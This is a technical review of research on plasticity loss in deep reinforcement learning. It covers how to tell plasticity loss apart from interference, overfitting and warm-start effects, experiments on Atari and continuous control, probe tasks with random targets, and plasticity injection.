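Fedus and colleagues did the second of these in Montezuma's Revenge. They copied the stuck agent's network and trained the copy on episodes that all started where the original had stalled. The copy no longer had to preserve the skills needed to get that far, so overwriting them did no harm. It soon passed the plateau and scored up to 14,500. A network with random weights, started from the same position, also passed the plateau.

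They concluded that the original agent suffered from interference, meaning that learning about later rooms damaged its behaviour in earlier ones. The result is also good evidence against plasticity loss as the main cause, because a copy that started from the stuck agent's weights could still learn the next part of the game. If the randomly initialised network had progressed while the copy stayed stuck, plasticity loss would have been the better explanation.

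A second experiment measured the interference directly. The researchers divided games into segments by score, trained the network on one segment and recorded how its temporal-difference errors changed in the others. They held the target network fixed so that the targets could not change. In Pong, training on one segment usually reduced the errors everywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in all the others. Interference also seems to be common in games without separate rooms. Across the whole Atari collection, copies of the agent that started from the original's highest-scoring position improved on the original's score in 75% of games, with a median gain of 25%.

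Klein and colleagues define plasticity loss without reference to forgetting. The same agent can have both problems, however, and a falling score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

### Too small a network

A network is too small if no setting of its weights would solve the task. When a network has lost plasticity, such a setting exists, but training can no longer easily reach it. Training a fresh network of the same size on the same data can show whether size is the problem. If the fresh network solves the task, the original was large enough.

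Researchers often try a larger network instead, but this test is less conclusive because a larger network might also lose plasticity more slowly, so an improvement would not show that the original network was too small. Fedus and colleagues doubled the capacity of their Rainbow agent and found a median improvement of only 7.4% across Atari games, compared with 25% from the copies. In Montezuma's Revenge, the larger agent never scored above 6,600. These results are evidence against network size as the explanation.

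### A task that has become harder

Some games speed up or add enemies as the player advances, so an agent's score can fall because the agent has reached a harder part. A fresh agent would also do badly there. Suppose an agent's score falls from 100 to 70 when the levels change. If a fresh agent with the same amount of training on the new levels reaches 72, the new levels account for nearly all of the fall. If it reaches 95, they account for about 5 points, and the old agent's training history accounts for the other 25.

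In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents on a growing collection of small mazes. They expected even an ideal learner's training score to fall as the collection became larger and harder to fit, so they compared each agent with one whose weights they reset before every addition. Agents that kept their weights benefited somewhat from earlier mazes, but they did worse than the reset agents on mazes outside the collection.

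### Overfitting and the primacy bias

An overfitted network predicts its training data well but new data badly, whereas a network that has lost plasticity struggles to fit new data even when it trains on them. In Nikishin and colleagues' account of the primacy bias, overfitting to early data causes the loss of plasticity.

Their first experiment took this to an extreme. A SAC agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 transitions and then made 100,000 updates on them, which they call heavy priming. With the usual minibatches of 256, the agent would use each transition about 256,000 times. The agent then returned to normal training, with one update per step. It had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

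The second experiment used a replay ratio of nine without priming, and the agent performed poorly. A new agent of the same kind, with fresh weights, then started with the failed agent's replay buffer. Its returns rose quickly to near the best possible level. This rules out both a lack of useful data and a network that is too small. The new agent also collected its own experience, so it did not learn from the failed agent's data alone, but it did make use of data that the failed agent could not exploit.

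Resetting the network during training gave a similar result. At a replay ratio of 32, SAC's performance across a set of control tasks more than doubled when it received new weights every 200,000 steps but kept its replay buffer. Resets brought no major benefit in some tasks where the original agent already succeeded, such as making a simulated cheetah run.

These experiments show that the damage lies in the trained network, but not that overfitting caused it. Weight penalties and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, are standard remedies for overfitting. Neither overcame the problem as resets did, which suggests that overfitting was not the cause.

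Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the priming experiment on a simpler task, in which a robot finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 random transitions and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them before normal training. The critic's value estimates for those transitions began at a sensible level and then diverged, whereas an overfitted critic should value them correctly. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the true discounted return cannot exceed 100, apart from SAC's bonus for random behaviour.

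They think the divergence begins with actions missing from the data. The bootstrapped target depends on the value of the actor's next action, and after so few transitions the critic has often never trained on that action. If the critic overestimates its value, the targets rise, which raises the estimates further, and Adam's running averages may speed up this growth. Forcing the actor to choose actions close to those in the buffer reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it, which supports this explanation. Rescaling the critic's features to a length of one prevented the divergence completely, and the agent began to learn as soon as priming ended.

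The agents could also recover without any remedy, although longer priming delayed recovery. In some runs, the value estimates dropped suddenly from very high to very low and the features came to span fewer directions. Some of these networks recovered and others did not, which might explain the permanent failures Nikishin and colleagues saw. Their robot was harder to control and their agent had a tenth of the data, so the two sets of results need not conflict.

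The word "primacy" may be misleading as well. When Hussing and colleagues trained SAC to make a humanoid run, without priming and at a replay ratio of 32, the values diverged at arbitrary points in training, not just near the start. They suspect that poor coverage of the possible states and actions matters more than how early the data arrive.

Hussing and colleagues give strong evidence against simple overfitting, but diverging values do not fully explain the failures at high replay ratios, because resets still helped agents whose features had been rescaled at the same high ratio. Diverging values also partly overlap with plasticity loss, although Hussing and colleagues treat them as different problems. A critic with hugely inflated estimates needs many updates to bring them down, so under a limited training budget it fits new targets worse than a fresh critic. That counts as plasticity loss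 under the budgeted definitions, whatever the cause. According to Klein and colleagues, researchers first blamed overfitting for failures at high replay ratios and have more recently blamed an early loss of plasticity.

### Warm-starting

The effect that early training can have on generalization is easier to see in image classifiers, because their behaviour doesn't affect the data they train on. Warm-starting a network means starting its training from weights learned on earlier data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained one classifier on half of the CIFAR-10 images and then on all of them, and another on all of them from random weights. The two fitted the training images equally well. With the Adam optimizer, the warm-started network was 74.4% accurate on unseen images and the other was 78.0% accurate. With plain gradient descent, the accuracies were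 51.7% and 56.2%.

Even a few passes over the first half of the photographs did harm. Logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers, was not significantly harmed. Its loss has no separate local minima, so the starting weights matter much less. With certain learning rates and minibatch sizes, a warm-started deep network did match a fresh one, but it then took about as long to train. Its final weights also bore little relation to its starting weights, so forgetting the earlier solution helped in this setting.

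Igl and colleagues proposed that networks keep "legacy features", which are useful enough to survive on new data but not the best ones for it. To test this, they trained classifiers on data with varying amounts of corruption, then on clean data. They measured how useful the features from the first stage were by training only a new final layer on them. Features that gave about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, while those that gave around 60% markedly lowered final accuracy on unseen images. The networks recovered well from the most heavily corrupted data, so dead or saturated neurons are unlikely to be the main cause.

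The damaged networks still gave good answers on the training images. When Igl and colleagues trained a fresh network to copy those answers, it recovered the lost accuracy on unseen images. They also periodically transferred a PPO agent's behaviour to a fresh network. In the video game Climber, this raised scores on new levels but not on the training levels, so the original agent's problem was poor generalization.

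### Trainability and generalizability

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, tested whether protecting trainability also protects generalizability. They warm-started several kinds of image network on a tenth of the data with half the labels randomized, then trained them on the full, correct data. Warm-started networks still reached near-perfect training accuracy but did worse on unseen images. Four methods designed to preserve trainability made the training loss fall faster, but none improved accuracy on unseen images. Moving the weights most of the way back towards their initial values improved that accuracy.

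In Juliani and Ash's PPO experiments, agents that kept their weights through a series of changed mazes earned less reward than fully reset agents, both in the mazes they trained on and in unseen ones. Juliani and Ash argue that this differs from overfitting, which improves training performance at the expense of generalization, whereas curing plasticity loss should improve both.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues changed the data once, while the PPO agents went through ten rounds of training. Lee and colleagues also note that earlier work found a loss of trainability mostly in small networks after prolonged training. The maze agents' networks had only two hidden layers. Training accuracy directly measures how well a classifier fits its data, while an agent's reward in its training mazes also depends on what it explores. A policy carried over from an earlier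 round may be nearly deterministic and try fewer actions than a fresh one. Lower training reward is therefore weaker evidence of lost trainability than lower training accuracy.

Researchers use the term "plasticity" differently. Lee and colleagues apply it to both trainability and generalizability. Berariu and colleagues' definition covers only generalizability, while Lyle and colleagues' definitions cover only trainability. Juliani and Ash say that researchers generally measure plasticity loss on training data and the warm-start problem on test data, but Juliani and Ash want remedies to address both problems.

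Reserving "plasticity" for trainability and reporting generalizability separately is clearer, because a network can lose either one alone and a remedy for one may not help the other. Random targets can also test trainability by itself, because they contain no pattern that would carry over to unseen data. Generalizability still matters to an agent that never leaves its training environment, since it must constantly estimate the values of states and actions it has not yet tried. If those estimates are bad enough, its score may stop rising even though its network can still fit whatever data it receives.

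## Falling performance over long or changing training

The most direct outward sign of plasticity loss is that an agent learns a later task more slowly, or to a lower level, than it learned the first one or than a fresh agent learns the same task. Researchers look for this by giving one agent a long series of tasks and plotting its return on each. Returns may also fall because the later tasks are harder, so researchers repeat the same tasks, draw new ones of equal difficulty, or compare the agent with a fresh one.

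### Returning to the same games

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a Rainbow agent played five Atari games in a fixed cycle. The agent spent 20 million frames on each game, so it returned to each one every 100 million frames. It kept its weights and replay buffer when it switched games. The buffer held one million frames, so it was full of data from the previous game at each switch, but that data was gone after a twentieth of the time on the new game.

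In most of the games, the agent did well on its first visit and much worse on later ones. It learned more slowly at each return, usually finished with a worse policy, and eventually did not improve at all. The decline was similar with ten games instead of five and with visits of 50 million frames, but milder with visits of 10 million frames. A DQN agent's performance also declined.

Abbas and colleagues compared the agent with an estimate of how an agent that starts every visit from scratch would perform. They repeated the learning curve from the first visit for all later visits instead of training new agents, since a fresh agent should do equally well each time on average. Each curve averages only five runs because some of the experiments took 50 days. They present the results as a demonstration that agents can fail in this way, not proof that they always do.

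Rainbow also forgot each game between visits, but forgetting alone cannot explain the decline, because an agent that forgot everything but could still learn would get back to its old level every time. Abbas and colleagues produced an agent much like this by replacing ReLU with the concatenated ReLU, or CReLU. CReLU applies ReLU to both a neuron's sum and the negative of that sum, so one of the two outputs is active unless the sum is exactly zero. The CReLU agent also forgot the games, but it matched or beat its earlier scores in all five. Agents with ReLU and CReLU did about equally well when they trained from scratch on one game, so the CReLU agent was not simply a better learner. A CReLU network with fewer weights than the original also kept its ability to learn, which is evidence against network size as the explanation.

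Changes inside the network fit the same account. In the game Alien, the researchers measured how far the weights moved during the first half of each visit. On the tenth visit, the weights moved 20% as far as on the first, compared with 75% in an agent that had played only Alien for as many frames. The training loss had grown large, so the smaller changes did not mean that the network had little left to learn. The gradients had shrunk almost to zero, and fewer than 1% of the neurons in the last hidden layers produced any output. An inactive ReLU neuron passes no gradient to its incoming weights, so the network could barely correct its errors. However, small weight changes are not a general sign of plasticity loss. In later experiments with PPO, Juliani and Ash found no significant linear relationship between the size of the weight changes and the reward.

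Milder changes did less harm. Some Atari games have several modes, which change the rules or controls but leave most of the game the same. When Rainbow cycled through modes of Breakout, its scores fell from one visit to the next, most in modes that gave the player new abilities, such as catching the ball. In Freeway, the agent relearned faster when it returned to a mode and beat its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it maintained its performance in all modes but one. Similarity between tasks seems to matter, but Abbas and colleagues found it hard to predict which differences would be harmful.

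### New tasks of equal difficulty

Plasticity loss is simpler to study in image classification because the network does not produce its own training data, as an agent does. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, built a long series of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. It made 250 passes over 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones. The 1,000 kinds of object give almost half a million possible pairs, and the average difficulty of the tasks does not change over the series.

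The networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, at every learning rate shown, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. At some learning rates, accuracy rose over the first tasks before it fell, so a short series of tasks would have made the network appear to be getting better at learning. These results are averages over 30 runs.

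A second image experiment showed the same delay. The network learned to recognize five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. Because the task gets harder as kinds are added, Dohare and colleagues trained a fresh network at each stage for comparison. The original network was more accurate than the fresh one up to 40 kinds, but its accuracy was 5% lower by 100 kinds.

They then tested agents, using PPO to train a simulated four-legged ant to walk forwards. Every two million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2.00. They drew the values on a logarithmic scale, so a value below 0.2 was as likely as one above it. Averaged over 100 runs, PPO did well until the first change and then did worse and worse.

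Part of the failure came from the oversized steps that Adam can take when the gradient suddenly jumps. When Dohare and colleagues made Adam's two running averages adapt at the same rate, PPO did much better, but its performance still declined after the first two changes of friction. If they had tested only standard Adam, the damage to the weights would have looked worse than it was.

Juliani and Ash trained PPO agents under three kinds of change. The agents collected blue jewels and avoided red ones in small mazes, over ten rounds of training with five runs per condition. In the "permute" condition, each round shuffled the positions of the cells in the agent's view in a new way. In "window", 100 new mazes replaced the previous 100. In "expand", the collection of mazes grew. Even an ideal learner's training reward should fall under expand, but it should stay level under permute and stay level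 or rise under window. A falling training curve therefore suggests plasticity loss without further comparison only in the permute and window conditions.

In both conditions, agents that kept their weights fell clearly behind reset agents. The window result is more surprising because training on 100 mazes made the agent worse at learning another 100, even though the task stayed the same and both sets came from the same random generator. Juliani and Ash also found significant losses under all three conditions in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels.

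### Decline on a task that stays the same

Performance can fall even when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues also trained the ant for 50 million steps with the friction fixed at an intermediate value. PPO's average return rose for about three million steps, which is when researchers usually stop such experiments, and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode and could not relearn to walk forwards efficiently. Two other simulated robots, a hopper and a two-legged walker, also got much worse in runs of up to 100 million steps.

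Dohare and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, because the agent lost a good policy it had already found, and to plasticity loss, because it then failed to find another. Plasticity loss is plausible because a fresh agent had learned the same task in three million steps. But the failing agent also collected different data from a fresh one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the network.

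Juliani and Ash saw no collapse when they trained their agents for longer on a single round, where the task stays fixed, so they attribute the later drops in performance to the changes between rounds.

Bordne and Biedenkapp tested the network itself during training rather than relying on returns alone. They ran SAC for a million steps on three tasks: humanoid walking, quadruped running and running with a two-legged walker. In some runs, they added a fixed amount of random noise to the agent's observations or actions. Plasticity fell within each task, with the largest drop early in training. Noise could speed up the loss on harder tasks but help preserve plasticity on easier ones.

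### Scores for the size of the decline

Learning curves are hard to compare across tasks, so *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) reduces each one to three numbers. MEAL is a benchmark in which teams of agents learn a series of tasks. In its main version, two agents share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. To test for plasticity loss, the researchers trained the agents on ten kitchens in turn, for 100 million steps each, and went through the series up to ten times.

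All three scores compare a later pass over a kitchen with the first. Let $r_{j,i}$ be the reward at step $i$ of pass $j$, with the first pass numbered 0. After smoothing the rewards, Tomilin and colleagues compute the average so far:

$$\bar r_j(t)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_{j,i}$$

The final-performance ratio divides the plateau $p_j$, the level reached by the end of a later pass, by the plateau of the first:

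$$\text{FPR}_j=\frac{p_j}{p_0}$$

If the plateau is 80 on the first pass and 60 on the tenth, the ratio is $60/80=0.75$. A ratio of 1 or more means no loss.

The other two scores use areas under curves, so they also reflect how quickly the agent learns:

$$\text{AUC-loss}_j=1-\frac{A_j}{A_0},\qquad \text{RAUC}_j=\frac{A_j^{\text{raw}}}{A_0^{\text{raw}}}$$

$A_j$ is the area under the curve of average reward so far, and $A_j^{\text{raw}}$ is the area under the unsmoothed reward, which is the total reward for the pass. A lower AUC-loss and a higher raw-area ratio (RAUC) are better.

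The name "final-performance ratio" is misleading. Tomilin and colleagues define the plateau as the value of $\bar r_j$ at the end of the pass, but that value is the average reward over the whole pass, not the reward at the end. Slow learning therefore lowers the ratio even if the agent eventually performs just as well. The table shows this for two hypothetical agents. On the first pass, each agent's reward climbs steadily to 80 during the first tenth of the pass and then stays there.

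| Tenth pass | Ratio of the levels at the end | FPR as defined | AUC-loss | RAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs to 60 in the first tenth | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Climbs to 80, but takes half the pass | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Under these definitions, FPR and RAUC are the same quantity apart from the smoothing, since an average is a total divided by a fixed length. AUC-loss is much more sensitive to a slow start because early rewards enter every later average. A reward in the first tenth of a pass counts about 64 times as much as one in the last tenth.

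In MEAL's ten-pass experiment, the average FPR was 0.891, the AUC-loss 0.201 and the RAUC 0.872. The agents therefore earned about 13% less reward on later passes than on the first. If the reward curve had been uniformly lower, the AUC-loss would also have been about 0.13, so the higher figure suggests that the agents mainly became slower at the start. The decline varied widely between kitchens, with almost none in two of the ten and a clear one in four.

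Tomilin and colleagues note that this loss is smaller than in earlier studies, although the agents took ten billion steps in all. They suspect the reason is the network's separate output layer for each kitchen. Another possible reason is that the agents trained less than the step count suggests. They collected data in 2,048 copies of the kitchen at once and made only 15,616 gradient updates per kitchen, or about 1.6 million over the whole experiment. With the usual Atari settings, Rainbow makes about 1.25 million updates in a single visit of 20 million frames.

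The scores also are not compared with those of a fresh network. By the time the agents first saw the tenth kitchen, they had trained on nine others, so any plasticity they had lost by then lowered the baseline too. On later passes, they started with an output layer already trained for that kitchen. Both effects could make the loss of plasticity look smaller than it was.

### Abrupt and gradual change

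Most of these experiments switch tasks abruptly, whereas the world often changes slowly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that the abrupt switches cause much of the observed plasticity loss. In one experiment, a network memorized random labels for images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly had to learn new random labels for the same images. In the gradual version, the labels changed gradually from the old ones to an even mixture of all possible labels, then to the new ones.

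When tasks switched suddenly, training accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 tasks and was at chance level after 50. The decline was smaller when each switch was split into two stages. With 50 stages, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, apart from a slight loss after task 35. Liu and Mou found the same pattern in a language experiment, where they mixed examples from the old and new tasks in changing proportions.

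Fading the labels may also have helped because, halfway through each switch, the network trains to give every label the same probability. This discourages extreme outputs and may partly undo the training on the previous task. It cannot explain the language result, where each example kept a definite answer. The experiments are therefore good evidence that gradual change does less harm in supervised learning, but none of them involved an agent.

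Liu and Mou also offer a proof, which assumes that the current weights lie in a smooth, bowl-shaped region of the loss with one lowest point. A small change in the task moves and reshapes the bowl only slightly, so the weights are still inside it and gradient descent can take them to the new lowest point. If this happens after every small change, the weights can follow the lowest point however large the total change is.

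A value-based agent does not meet these conditions. The proof requires training to settle after each small change, but the agent's bootstrapped targets move before its network has fitted them. Even on one fixed task, the agent's experience changes suddenly at times as well as drifting slowly. For example, the first reward in a game, or the first visit to a new room, can change both inputs and targets within a few updates.

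*Plasticine* (2025), a software framework for studying plasticity loss in agents, treats ordinary single-task training as the mildest of several levels of non-stationarity, on the view that more change brings more loss. The Atari modes broadly fit that ordering. But losses can be serious even at the mildest level, as they were for the ant with constant friction and the SAC agents of Bordne and Biedenkapp. SAC also updates its target network in small steps, which avoids the sudden jumps in targets that occur when an agent periodically copies all its weights across.

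Dohare and colleagues also had a supervised counterexample. Their network predicted a number from a string of bits, a few of which changed slowly, one at a time. Its error fell and then rose with all six activation functions they tried, and with ReLU it rose to that of a linear network. But the network had only five hidden neurons and could not represent the correct answer exactly, so the result may not carry over to large networks.

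The closest test with agents is by Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*. They made a small change to the body mass of four simulated robots every ten episodes. Methods that protect what the network has learned outperformed methods that restore plasticity by resetting the last layers or reinitializing little-used neurons. Chua and colleagues conclude that the agents' decline came mainly from instability rather than a lack of plasticity.

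The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The robots' mass kept returning to earlier values, so old skills remained useful, and a reset destroys skills as well as restoring plasticity. Even if the network had lost some plasticity, the resets may have done badly because the harm from losing skills outweighed the benefit of restoring plasticity. Training a fresh network on data from late in the run would be a more direct test of plasticity loss.

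Sudden task switches probably make plasticity loss worse, so experiments that use them may overstate how much plasticity an agent would lose in a slowly changing environment. But plasticity loss also occurs without them, in agents that train on one unchanging task.

### What return curves leave open

A return curve reflects the network's ability to learn along with everything else that affects the score, even when it is compared with a fresh agent's curve. Dohare and colleagues point out that an agent's ability to learn is hard to separate from its ability to generate informative data. An agent that explores less than a fresh one may learn less, even if its network is just as plastic.

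A remedy for plasticity loss may also raise the return for another reason. Juliani and Ash trained PPO agents on Montezuma's Revenge with an exploration bonus and one of two such remedies. One shrinks all the weights very slightly after each update and mixes in a tiny amount of fresh random weights. The other penalizes the distance between the weights and their initial values. Both raised the average reward over 20 runs. They may have preserved plasticity, but keeping the policy network's weights closer to random ones may also have made the agent act more randomly, which could have helped it find new rooms.

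In the noisy control tasks, a low score can have several causes. When Bordne and Biedenkapp added noise to the observations, SAC's returns fell sharply on the two harder tasks. Some of that fall was unavoidable because the agent could no longer observe its exact state. Periodic resets helped, and their advantage over plain SAC grew with the noise, which is consistent with plasticity loss also being involved. In the hardest settings, however, the main failure was that the critic's value estimates became unstable. The researchers could distinguish this from a gradual loss of plasticity only because they also recorded the largest value estimates and tested the network on new targets. At the highest noise level on the humanoid task, agents with and without remedies all ended with about the same return.

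A steady performance curve can be just as misleading. Skills from earlier tasks may make up for slower learning, and according to Dohare and colleagues, a large replay buffer can hide the effect of new data. Easy tasks also hide slower learning. If an agent needs only a twentieth of each visit to master a game, it could learn ten times more slowly and still finish every visit at the same level.

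## Testing a saved network on new targets, and adding fresh weights

Two tests assess the network more directly than a return curve does. In a probe task, researchers train a copy of the network on new targets and measure the remaining error. In plasticity injection, they add fresh weights to an agent partway through training, without changing its current predictions, and check whether its score improves.

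### The probe procedure

A probe leaves the agent itself untouched. The researcher takes these steps:

1. Pause training and copy the network's weights.
2. Copy the optimizer's running averages too, or start them afresh.
3. Draw a set of inputs, usually states from the replay buffer.
4. Generate a new target for each input.
5. Train the copy on these pairs for a fixed number of updates.
6. Record the loss, then discard the copy and resume the agent's training from where it stopped.

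One target function may happen to be easy, so researchers repeat the test with several and average the results. If the average loss rises from one checkpoint to the next, the network has become worse at fitting new targets.

Lyle and colleagues published the two best-known protocols in 2022 and 2023. In the table, $f$ is a network with random weights. QR-DQN is a version of DQN that estimates the distribution of possible returns instead of only the average.

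| | 2022 protocol | 2023 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | DQN, QR-DQN and Rainbow | DQN |
| Tasks | Five Atari games | Small image-labelling tasks |
| Interval between probes | 1 million frames | 5,000 updates |
| Target for input $x$ | $f(x)$ | $a+\sin(10^5 f(x))$ |
| Functions per checkpoint | 10 | 10 |
| Updates per function | 50,000 or 10,000 | 2,000 |

The 2022 budget is uncertain because the main text gives 50,000 updates and the appendix gives 10,000, with minibatches of 32.

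In the 2022 experiments, all three kinds of agent became modestly worse on average at fitting the random targets in most of the games. Some of this decline may have come from the inputs. Each checkpoint trained on states from its own replay buffer, and a more skilled agent may reach more varied states, on which the same random function is harder to fit. Training a fresh network on each set of states would show how much of the decline came from the inputs.

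The 2023 tasks mostly avoid the problem. The agent sees a small photograph or a handwritten digit and earns a reward for choosing the matching label. In two of the three versions, the next image is random whatever the agent does, so the input distribution stays the same and only the bootstrapped targets change, yet networks still lost plasticity. Testing this often takes a lot of computation, since ten functions at 2,000 updates each require 20,000 updates, four times as many as the agent makes between probes.

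### How hard the targets should be

A network with random weights tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which makes its outputs fairly easy targets to learn. Suppose $f$ gives 0.30000 for one state and 0.30002 for a similar one. The 2022 targets for these states would be practically the same. The 2023 formula multiplies the outputs by 100,000, giving 30,000 and 30,002, and then takes their sines, which are about −0.80 and −0.21, so the network has to learn a separate answer for each state.

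The result of a probe depends on how hard its targets are. In 2022, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on a series of random functions of 1,000 images of digits. Some of the larger networks showed a loss of capacity on jagged functions but not on smooth ones. The loss was easiest to measure when a fresh network could reach a low error but could not solve the task trivially. Every checkpoint passes a probe that is too easy, and even a fresh network fails one that is too hard. Therefore, a probe that shows no plasticity loss rules it out only for targets of similar difficulty.

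Without the offset $a$, an agent whose network predicts values around 20 would start the probe with a squared error above 400, while a fresh network with outputs near zero would start at about 0.5. The probe would then mostly measure how quickly the agent's network can lower all its outputs. Setting $a$ to the network's mean prediction removes that handicap, but the probe then no longer tests how well the network can shift all its outputs together. Agents often need to make such a shift, because finding a new source of reward can raise the values of many states.

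### Slow learning or an early plateau

A high loss after 2,000 updates can mean that the network is still improving slowly or that it stopped improving early. To distinguish between the two, Lyle and colleagues looked at the full learning curves for checkpoints of a convolutional network (one built from layers of image filters), saved at different points in its training on the photograph task. Early checkpoints reached a low loss quickly. The later the checkpoint, the more slowly its loss fell, but it did not level off at a high value, as it would if the network were trapped in a poor solution.

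The later curves were also more erratic. An update sometimes raised the loss on the same minibatch used to compute its gradient, which suggests that the loss had become harder to reduce with steps of the usual size. This pattern may not hold for every network that has lost plasticity. If all of a network's ReLU neurons were stuck at zero, its loss would plateau from the first update. Plotting the whole curve distinguishes the two cases without extra training.

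### Probing a policy network

Most probes test value networks, which output numbers. PPO's actor outputs probabilities, so it needs a different measure of error. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, trained the actor to match the action probabilities of a random policy network, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss:

$$D(s)=\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid s)}{q(a\mid s)}$$

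Here $p$ is the random network's probability for action $a$ in state $s$, and $q$ is the tested actor's. The divergence is zero when the two networks agree everywhere. If the random network gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each and the actor gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. The critic used squared error, as usual.

The actor and critic both became worse at fitting these targets as PPO trained on Atari and MuJoCo tasks. The actor's error rose most steeply around the time its features collapsed into a few directions. In some tasks the actor's performance also collapsed, even when the critic was still in good condition, so testing only the critic can miss the failure.

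Moalla and colleagues tested every checkpoint on the same inputs, a fixed set of states that the random network had reached during play. This rules out the input drift that complicates the 2022 results. But a skilled agent may rarely visit the states a random policy reaches, so its ability to change its predictions there may matter little.

### Whether probe scores track returns

A probe is more useful if its score helps predict how well the agent will perform. Bordne and Biedenkapp compared each SAC critic's average probe score over training with the agent's final return. On the quadruped task, most runs that ended no better than a random agent had lost nearly all their plasticity, and runs that kept more of it tended to earn higher returns. The humanoid task showed the same trend more weakly, and agents that had lost only a little plasticity often failed when the observations were very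 noisy. On the easiest task, running with a two-legged walker, agents with more plastic critics tended to earn slightly lower returns.

A plausible explanation for the walker result is that an agent that has already found a good policy for an easy task may have little left to learn, so losing plasticity does it little harm. The quadruped result is harder to interpret. Plain SAC's value estimates diverged on that task at the highest noise level, and divergence could ruin both the policy and the probe score. A correlation across runs therefore doesn't show that plasticity loss caused the poor return.

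### Random targets or likely ones

An agent has to fit the values of its own future policies, which usually resemble those of its current one, rather than targets like the sine of a random network's output. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) built a series of prediction tasks from such values. They trained an agent for 200 million frames on Up n Down, an Atari driving game, and saved its policy every 10 million frames. For each saved policy, they collected states that it visited and estimated their values from the rewards that followed, without bootstrapping.

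One network then trained on these tasks in order, for 1,000 iterations each, keeping its weights from task to task. A second network started each task with new random weights. The second network fitted every task, but the first took longer and longer to reduce its training error, even though the tasks were related and earlier training might have helped. Both networks learned from the same fixed data, so exploration cannot explain the difference.

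This illustration comes from a single game and compresses 200 million frames of gradual change into a short series of jumps. Still, it answers one objection to random probes, that a network might struggle with meaningless targets but cope well with realistic ones.

Random targets don't favour any particular future task, and results on them don't reflect the useful features a network has already learned. An agent benefits from those features, so a probe with random targets may predict learning problems that the agent never has.

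Likely future targets seem better than random ones for predicting whether a particular agent will get stuck. A researcher can obtain them after a run has finished, for example by training the checkpoint from 50 million frames on the measured values of the policy from 60 million frames. Values from real returns are safer than the network's own bootstrapped targets, which a failed network may fit perfectly. Random targets are more suitable for comparing networks across different tasks.

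With either choice, a low error does not guarantee good behaviour. In the image-labelling tasks, a value network with a mean squared error of only 0.1 could still give a policy no better than random guessing. An agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so when the actions' true values are close together, small errors can change which action it picks.

### How plasticity injection works

Resetting part of a network gives an agent fresh weights but erases what the old ones had learned. The agent's predictions change abruptly, so its score drops for a while and it tries different actions. If the score later rises above its old level, either the fresh weights or the experience gained from those actions could be responsible.

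Nikishin and colleagues designed plasticity injection to add fresh weights without this disruption. They divide the network into an encoder, $e(x)$, made up of the early layers, and a head, $h_\theta$, which turns the encoder's output into values. Before the injection, the network outputs $h_\theta(e(x))$.

Adding a second head with random weights $\theta'_1$ would supply fresh weights, but it would also add its random output to every prediction. Subtracting an exact copy of the new head, with weights $\theta'_2$, cancels that output:

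$$Q(x)=\underbrace{h_\theta(e(x))}_{\text{frozen}}+\underbrace{h_{\theta'_1}(e(x))}_{\text{trained}}-\underbrace{h_{\theta'_2}(e(x))}_{\text{frozen}}$$

At first $\theta'_1=\theta'_2$, so the last two terms cancel for every input and the predictions stay as they were. From then on only $\theta'_1$ and the encoder change. For a target $y$ and a squared error, the gradient for the new head is

$$\nabla_{\theta'_1}(y-Q(x))^2=-2\,(y-Q(x))\,\nabla_{\theta'_1}h_{\theta'_1}(e(x))$$

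The size of the error still depends on the old predictions, but the last factor is the same as for a head at its random starting weights, so dead neurons in the old head cannot block learning in the new one.

Suppose the old head predicts 5.0 for some action and the new head initially outputs 0.3. The prediction is $5.0+0.3-0.3=5.0$. If the target rises to 6.0, the new head can learn to output 1.3, which gives $5.0+1.3-0.3=6.0$. The new head only has to learn a correction to the old prediction.

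After plasticity injection, the network has three heads instead of one, but the same number of trainable weights. To use injection as a test, a researcher copies a stalled agent, applies injection to the copy, and compares its later scores with the original's.

### Results on Atari

Nikishin and colleagues tested this on 57 Atari games with double DQN, a version of DQN that overestimates values less. They trained each agent for 200 million frames with three random seeds, and applied the injection after 25, 50 or 100 million frames. The head was the last two of the network's five layers.

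In Phoenix, the original agent had stopped improving, and the injection roughly doubled its final score. Injecting at 25 million frames already helped, which suggests that plasticity loss had begun by then. In Space Invaders, the original agent kept improving but more and more slowly, and the injected agent pulled ahead late in training. The timing of the injection made little difference in that game. In Robotank, where the original agent was learning steadily, the injection did not help.

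In Assault, the agent stalled at about 2,800 points with or without fresh weights. The researchers watched a recording of a strong player and saw that enemies begin to arrive from the sides at around that score. Until then, shooting left and right had been useless, and the agent had learned to ignore both actions. Poor exploration explains this plateau better than plasticity loss does.

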